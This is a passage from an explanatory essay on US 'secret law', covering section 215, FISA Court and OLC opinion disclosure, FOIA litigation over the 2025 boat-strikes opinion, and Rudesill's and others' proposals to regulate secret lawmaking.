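Donesa (2014), in *Is “Secret Law” Really Either?*, rejected the label “secret law” for section 215 because Congress had been told about the program. The administration had briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees. Before the votes to renew section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the administration also sent the intelligence committees a classified description of the program that other members could read. Congress then renewed the provision unchanged. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a statute accept an established interpretation of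 it, so on this view Congress had adopted the government's reading through the ordinary legislative process.

Under Rudesill's definition, the court's interpretation was secret law because the public had no access to it, no matter how many legislators did. A legislator who read the description could not discuss it with constituents, ask an outside expert whether it was right, or explain a vote against it. Voters could not reward or punish anyone for a decision they didn't know about.

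Donesa's argument works better as a defense against the charge that the executive branch deceived Congress. Many more people in the government knew about the phone-records program than about Yoo's opinions, which only a handful of officials had seen. But in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not forward the administration's invitation to read the description, so newly elected representatives voted without it. The Second Circuit also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the secret interpretation, reasoning that legislators could not have ratified an interpretation that many of them, and the public, knew nothing about.

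### What disclosure changed

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than a month after the Second Circuit's decision. The act banned bulk collection under section 215 and required the government to request records using a specific term, such as a person's name or an account. The FISA Court publicly rejected the Second Circuit's reading of section 215, declared that the ruling did not bind it, and allowed bulk collection to continue through a transition period. The NSA's program ended that November.

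The act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every FISA Court decision that contains "a significant construction or interpretation" of law and to publish it as fully as practicable. The court must appoint an outside lawyer to argue in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day limit for each publication review.

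The publication rule has wide exceptions. Executive officials decide which interpretations are significant, and the Brennan Center points out that no one outside the executive branch can check their decisions. Officials can redact parts of an opinion. They can also withhold all of it on national security grounds and issue a summary, which must include as much detail as security allows. People who want more have little recourse in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider the ACLU's claim that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see the FISA Court's significant opinions.

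The Brennan Center counted 88 FISA Court orders and opinions made public between 2013 and its 2016 report, compared with five in the previous 35 years. But most of the important older decisions stayed secret. Of the opinions and orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 that the attorney general had considered significant, 25 to 30 were still classified.

Disclosure gave voters and legislators a chance to respond, but it did not always lead Congress to restrict the government. After the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception of calls and emails in 2005, Congress authorized much of it in 2008, with the FISA Court approving general procedures instead of individual targets. Publication of the interrogation opinions also did not lead to prosecutions of officers who had stayed within OLC's advice. The Obama administration promised in 2009 not to prosecute them, which bore out Goldsmith's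 prediction.

### FOIA, the al-Awlaki opinion and the duty to inform committees

Three FOIA exemptions matter for OLC opinions. They cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged material, including internal deliberations and lawyers' advice. Courts have held that officials cannot use the privilege exemption to hide an agency's working law.

The ACLU and the *New York Times* used FOIA to obtain the best-known opinion on targeted killing. It concerned Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government described as a leader of al Qaeda in Yemen. In July 2010, OLC concluded that the federal statute against one American murdering another abroad did not cover a killing carried out under lawful public authority, such as a military strike on an enemy in wartime. A US drone strike killed al-Awlaki in Yemen in September 2011. As with the interrogation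 opinions, officials were relying on an exception that did not appear in the public text of a criminal law.

In 2014, the Second Circuit ordered the government to release a redacted version of an Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion on targeted killing. It ruled on the narrow ground that the government had given up its right to keep the legal reasoning secret, because officials had already disclosed much of it in speeches and a Justice Department white paper. This creates a poor incentive, since an administration could keep more of its law secret by saying less in public. The same court later allowed the government to withhold other opinions on targeted killing, holding that classified OLC opinions could stay secret whether or not they were working law.

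Congress also has a partial check, because since 2010 the executive branch has had to tell the congressional intelligence committees the legal basis for intelligence activities, including covert operations. This makes it harder to keep a legal theory deeply secret, but officials can describe a legal basis without handing over the opinion. The Obama administration at first refused to give the committees its opinions on targeted killing. It provided some after the white paper leaked, but had still not provided several others when the Brennan Center reported in 2016.

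The Brennan Center also used FOIA to estimate how many OLC opinions were classified. It found at least 135 classified opinions from 1998 to 2013 and 529 unclassified ones, so about one in five was classified. The figure of 135 is a minimum because several of OLC's lists may overlap, and the Brennan Center assumed that they overlapped completely. With no overlap, the total would be 162, or about 23 percent. OLC also keeps no complete list of opinions in its most restricted category, because almost no one has clearance for all the programs involved. At least 74 opinions, memoranda and letters from 2002 to 2009 on subjects such as detention, interrogation and intelligence gathering remained wholly classified.

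### The 2025 opinion on boat strikes

A classified OLC opinion is again part of a dispute over military force. On September 2, 2025, the US military began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. OLC issued its opinion on the strikes three days later. The Intercept (2025), citing three government officials, reported that OLC meant the opinion to shield service members from prosecution. By September 30, 2026, the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes* (2026).

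At first the administration would not officially acknowledge the opinion. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to confirm its existence at a Senate hearing. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025) describes how a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged it at a different hearing the same day. That November, the administration let members of Congress and their staffs read the opinion. One senator said afterward that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", a description the public cannot assess.

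The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for the opinion under FOIA. On September 30, 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as the effective law governing the strikes. That made it working law, so the privileges for deliberations and lawyers' advice no longer protected it. The ruling comes close to adopting Rudesill's description of such opinions. It also shows that the Justice Department's usual argument, that OLC only advises and the agency decides, can fail when the agency plainly follows the advice.

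The government has another defense, the privilege for communications that inform a president's decisions. Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, explained that the government can lose this privilege by circulating a document beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than informing those decisions. He ordered officials to tell him, privately if they wished, who had seen the opinion and why. They asked him to withdraw the order, arguing that circulation inside the executive branch could never end the privilege and that the demand violated the separation of powers. On October 27 he called each argument "baseless" and refused.

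Under this legal test, the government has a stronger claim to keep the opinion secret when fewer people have read it, even though it governs what a much larger number of service members do. The Pentagon's general counsel swore that only a limited number of senior officials, commanders and their lawyers had seen the department's copy. Most of those who carry out the strikes may therefore be relying for legal protection on an opinion they cannot read.

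In mid-November 2026, the government filed a further declaration and answered Judge Engelmayer's questions about it, according to the docket in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. He had not yet issued a final ruling, and the opinion remained secret. He also has not ruled on the government's separate claim that the opinion is properly classified. That claim could keep the opinion secret even if he finds that the government has lost the presidential privilege, because the Second Circuit has allowed classification to protect working law.

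## Whether to accept, abolish or regulate secret law

The United States could accept secret law as it is, abolish it, or regulate it. In a short summary from April 2016, *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, Rudesill leaves that choice to citizens and their elected officials. His proposed rules are for use if the country decides to keep some secret law.

### The case for accepting it

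The best reason to accept secret law is that abolishing it may leave secret programs with less law. Intelligence agencies would still run classified operations, and someone has to set limits on them. Classified annexes and court orders make those limits binding, unlike the old committee letters. Secrecy also makes it harder for targets to avoid surveillance.

Members of Congress and FISA Court judges already review much of this law. Supporters of the present system can fairly argue that elected representatives review it on the public's behalf.

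More disclosure could also lead officials to write less down. Reports in 2015 indicated that agencies were asking OLC for fewer opinions because they feared the opinions would become public. According to the Knight Institute's *The Office of Legal Counsel Discloses Classified List of Opinions*, OLC has argued that disclosure may discourage policymakers from consulting it or lead agencies to ask for unwritten advice. (The institute is a free-speech organization at Columbia University that has sued OLC for its opinions.) Inspectors general, courts and later administrations would find unwritten advice much harder to check.

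That would be a serious problem, but a drop in requests could have other causes. By 2015, for example, OLC had answered many of the main legal questions about counterterrorism. Officials also have a strong incentive to seek written opinions, which protect them from prosecution. And fear of immediate publication is a reason to delay disclosure, but not to keep an opinion secret for decades.

### The case for abolishing it

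Senator Ron Wyden accepts that intelligence agencies need secret operations but argues that they should not rely on secret law. In his view, voters have to know what the law permits before they can decide whether it permits too much. His experience with section 215, which he could not explain to voters, is strong evidence against the claim that congressional review is enough.

The law professor Heidi Kitrosser bases her objection on the separation of powers. She argues that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which normally works in the open, and gives the execution of the laws to a president who may sometimes act in secret. Public law limits what the president does in secret, and Congress can tighten those limits, but executive officials who write secret law can set their own. Her argument is strongest against secret presidential directives and OLC opinions, and weaker against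 annexes, which Congress itself chooses to write.

Goitein's report for the Brennan Center adds the practical argument that officials would stretch any permission to make occasional secret law. She does not recommend a ban but would turn to one if stricter limits failed.

A ban would be difficult to enforce because officials could call a binding rule a policy or deliver it orally, and outsiders could not look for a rule that nobody had announced. Rudesill proposes regulation because secret law meets a real need but has grown without agreed limits. All three branches make it, and each complains about the others. His rules would let officials keep some law secret while telling the public enough to object.

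### Public law overrides secret law

A hypothetical case shows how the rules would work. A public statute lets an intelligence agency buy commercial records about foreigners. In early 2027, the agency asks OLC whether it may buy a set of hotel bookings that covers both foreigners and Americans. OLC answers in a classified opinion to keep foreign spies from learning which records the agency uses.

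Rudesill's Public Law Supremacy Rule would require officials to avoid conflicts between secret and public law, or resolve them in favor of public law. Officials would also have to respect what most people understand a statute to be for, and could not get around it with secret interpretations that are aggressive or surprising, or that expand the government's power. OLC therefore could not decide that the Americans' bookings count as records about foreigners on the grounds that they are in the same file. It could tell the agency to remove those bookings before using the data, or the administration could ask Congress to amend the statute.

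The Brennan Center agrees with the aim but doubts that the rule would work, because lawyers who stretch a statute rarely admit that they are contradicting it. Goitein would instead list the kinds of legal conclusion that may never be secret. She takes three from a 2008 bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved but the full Senate never considered:

- that a statute is unconstitutional;
- that officials should read a statute in a particular way to avoid a conflict with the president's constitutional powers;
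- that a later statute replaced an earlier one without saying so.

The bill would have required OLC to report such conclusions to Congress, while Goitein would have them made public. She would also bar secret interpretations that contradict most public court decisions or that no public decision supports.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who studies surveillance, proposed a related rule for judges in 2014. If a national security surveillance statute is ambiguous about the government's powers, the court should read it narrowly, in favor of the individual. The government would then have to ask Congress for any wider power. Kerr adapted the idea from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

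Goitein thinks officials could manipulate the word "ambiguity" as easily as Rudesill's "surprising" and "aggressive". Her own test is firmer, but lawyers could work around it too. To defend the phone-records program, for example, the government cited public decisions that gave grand juries broad power to demand documents, although none had allowed collection on that scale. Kerr's rule is more useful in such a case because it gives a judge a way to decide when each side has a plausible argument. But it applies only to judges and surveillance statutes, so it would not affect an OLC opinion on interrogation.

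Congress already applies a narrow version of public law supremacy to its annexes. Under the 2026 intelligence act, secret funding cannot make an activity lawful if no other law allows it.

### No secret crimes and no secret duties for outsiders

Rudesill's Anti-Kafka Principle would stop officials from using secret law to create a crime, widen the definition of an existing one, or impose duties on people outside the government. The hotel opinion could set rules for the agency's employees, but it could not require a hotel chain to hand over its bookings or make it a crime for a hotel clerk to talk about the sale.

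Few people oppose the principle. The Brennan Center endorses it, and even Berenson objected to secret rules for private conduct. But it would have stopped few of the practices that made secret law a public issue. OLC's interrogation opinions narrowed a criminal statute and imposed no duty on outsiders, so only the supremacy rule would have covered them. The phone-records orders are a harder case because the companies knew what the court had ordered them to do, but their duty depended on an interpretation that nobody could have found by reading section 215.

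### Public notice of every secret law

Rudesill would require a public notice, which he calls a "bell ringer", whenever officials make secret law. The notice would name the body that made the law and give the law's date, general subject and expiry date. For the hotel opinion, the Justice Department might announce that OLC had issued an opinion on March 1, 2027, about buying commercial records for intelligence, expiring on March 1, 2031. Readers would not learn that the opinion concerned hotels or what OLC had concluded, but they could ask their representatives to read it, and journalists could request it under FOIA.

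If a notice's description of the subject named a country, it could expose a covert operation there, but a description as vague as "intelligence activities" would give the public almost no information. Officials would be tempted to choose the vaguer wording, though even a count of new secret laws would be more than the public gets now.

Other scholars have taken up this rule more clearly than his other rules. Goitein proposes a regularly updated public index of all secret law, partly because people cannot use FOIA to request documents they have never heard of. Manes cites both Rudesill and Goitein for the principle that the public must always know that a secret law exists. Goitein also credits Rudesill with measuring secret legislation for the first time, and Hafetz uses Rudesill's definition. This agreement is not fully independent, since Goitein thanks Rudesill for conversations and correspondence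 and Manes thanks him for comments on drafts.

The Justice Department has partly adopted the idea, mainly because of lawsuits. In May 2023, OLC released a new index of its unclassified opinions from 1998 to 2019. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had sued over an incomplete and heavily redacted earlier version. Most of the opinions on OLC's indexes remained unpublished, so they could still count as secret law. Just Security's *Inching Toward a More Transparent Office of Legal Counsel* also noted that the new index left out Obama-era advice on the debt ceiling, and that OLC had published no index for opinions after 2019. Lawmakers had proposed requiring OLC to publish its opinions and indexes.

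In November 2023, under a settlement with the Knight Institute, OLC released the titles of classified opinions written between 1974 and 2021. The titles showed that OLC had advised on electronic surveillance in Berlin during the Cold War, the monitoring of the American Indian Movement, and the FBI's files on the playwright Bertolt Brecht. According to the Knight Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*, the list omits opinions classified above Top Secret, so the most closely held opinions remain deep secrets. The release is good evidence that officials can disclose an opinion's title without disclosing the opinion itself. But some of the titles were 49 years old, and Rudesill wants the government to give notice while people can still influence what it does.

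### Expiry and early publication

Rudesill suggests that secret law should expire or become public after about four years. At a minimum, each presidential administration should have to decide whether to keep existing secret law secret and in force. Under the four-year limit, the hotel opinion would lapse in March 2031 or OLC would publish it, perhaps with the hotels' names removed. If officials renewed it in secret, the public would receive a new notice of the renewal.

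Goitein doubts that a four-year limit is enough. She cites the law professor Emily Berman, who observes that Congress tends to renew expiring national security laws automatically. A time limit can even help a controversial law pass, because legislators think of the law as temporary. Goitein would therefore allow only two renewals, each approved unanimously by a panel from several agencies, so that no law could stay secret for more than 12 years. Manes mentions a stricter version, in which executive branch law would become public within 12 months unless Congress voted to keep it secret. He doubts this is practical, because Congress would have to make so many decisions.

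Expiry suits some kinds of secret law better than others. The Schedule of Authorizations already covers only one year. But if an OLC opinion lapses, the statute it interpreted is still in force, and OLC's lawyers can reach the same conclusion again. The publication date of a legal opinion therefore matters more than its expiry date.

The closest thing to early publication in current law is the USA FREEDOM Act's rule for significant FISA Court opinions, which now has a 180-day deadline. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on September 24 that officials had missed the deadline for one opinion by almost two weeks. This delay is short by the standards of secret law, but the opinion could have strengthened the case for reforming surveillance law. A publication deadline needs someone who can enforce it. For annexes, Congress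 has done the opposite by banning publication of most of the Schedule.

Publication would also achieve little if the published text were too vague. Hafetz, writing in Just Security, sees vagueness behind much of what people call secret law. If the hotel opinion let the agency keep Americans' bookings when "necessary", a hotel guest would learn little from its publication in 2031. Hafetz points to the cases brought by prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, in which courts made the standards for detention more precise. He offers such judicial review as a supplement to Rudesill's rules.

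The Guantánamo cases also support Rudesill's concern about secrecy, because they show that judges can make a vague rule more precise without making it more public. The Brennan Center reports that many of the decisions are so heavily redacted that only people with security clearances fully understand the standard for wartime detention. In one case, the court withdrew an opinion and replaced it with a version that omitted more than eight pages and did not mention the cuts.

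### Review by several bodies

Rudesill would also have more people inside the government review secret law. Several executive offices would examine it, every member of Congress could read it, and a corps of nonpartisan lawyers with security clearances would help with the review. Soon after OLC finished the hotel opinion, a senator who did not sit on the intelligence committee could read it and ask one of these lawyers whether it fit the statute. The public would learn nothing more at that stage, but the senator could press the administration to publish the opinion or ask Congress to overrule it.

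The lawyers would help, since few members read the annexes they are entitled to see. Wider review within the executive branch could also help. The Brennan Center cites a *New York Times* report that four lawyers prepared the legal justification for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden and could not consult even the attorney general.

Goitein would go further and have a panel of senior officials from several agencies decide whether a law may be secret. Her model is an existing panel that hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents. Historically, about 75 percent of those appeals have succeeded. Aftergood thinks this is because officials respect genuine security secrets but have no stake in protecting another agency from embarrassment. Many of the documents the panel reviews are old, so it might be more cautious about law that agencies still use.

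Her panel would allow secrecy only if disclosure was highly likely to cause death, serious injury, or significant economic or property damage. At present, officials may classify information if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security.

Review inside the government can improve legal reasoning, but it gives voters no say. Goldsmith, the former head of OLC, has observed that the intelligence committees have little incentive to fight the executive branch in secret. Members get no public credit for winning, and Goitein adds that they risk blame if a terrorist attack follows. Letting all of Congress read secret law would probably help somewhat, but the public still could not check what members said about it, as happened when one senator warned that the boat-strikes opinion set no real limits.

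### Who would enforce the rules

The Brennan Center points out that a president could make most of its reforms by revising the executive order on classification. This would be quick, but a later president could reverse the order or, in OLC's view, secretly depart from it.

Manes prefers a framework statute, a general law on when the executive branch may keep law secret. Congress would amend FOIA so that agencies could no longer use its ordinary national security exemption to withhold binding legal texts. To keep such a text secret, an agency would have to meet a higher standard and explain why it could not disclose more. Courts could review the explanation and, unlike under FOIA now, order the agency to publish a summary.

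Congress has seldom limited secret law, so Manes also wants courts to press it to act. Judges would read a statute as permitting secret law only if Congress had clearly said so. If Congress did nothing, the law would become public, rather than staying secret as it does now. In the boat-strikes lawsuit, for example, the government could no longer keep the opinion secret just by showing that it is properly classified.

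Manes acknowledges that some scholars think judges should not create presumptions of this kind. He also acknowledges that Congress could respond to a ruling by approving secrecy in that one case, as it did after a court ordered the release of photographs of detainee abuse, or could give officials broad permission to make secret law. Manes accepts these risks because Congress would at least have to make the decision in public.

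His proposal suits the executive branch but would do little about annexes, because FOIA does not apply to Congress and the public statutes that incorporate annexes already authorize them clearly. Rudesill's rules cover all three branches but lack an equally strong means of enforcement.

Rudesill has continued to argue for reform. In July 2024 he discussed his recommendations on The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School's *NSL Unscripted* (2024), an Army podcast for national security lawyers. The episode's description calls OLC's opinions "pseudo-binding", a weaker term than his article's definition of secret law would suggest. His author page, Just Security's *Dakota S. Rudesill*, lists a January 2025 article in which he urged Congress to bring secret law to light, especially law made by the executive branch, although the most original research in his 2015 article was about Congress.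 In March 2026 he discussed secret law and the Iran war on public radio, according to the Mershon Center's *Rudesill on NPR* (2026).
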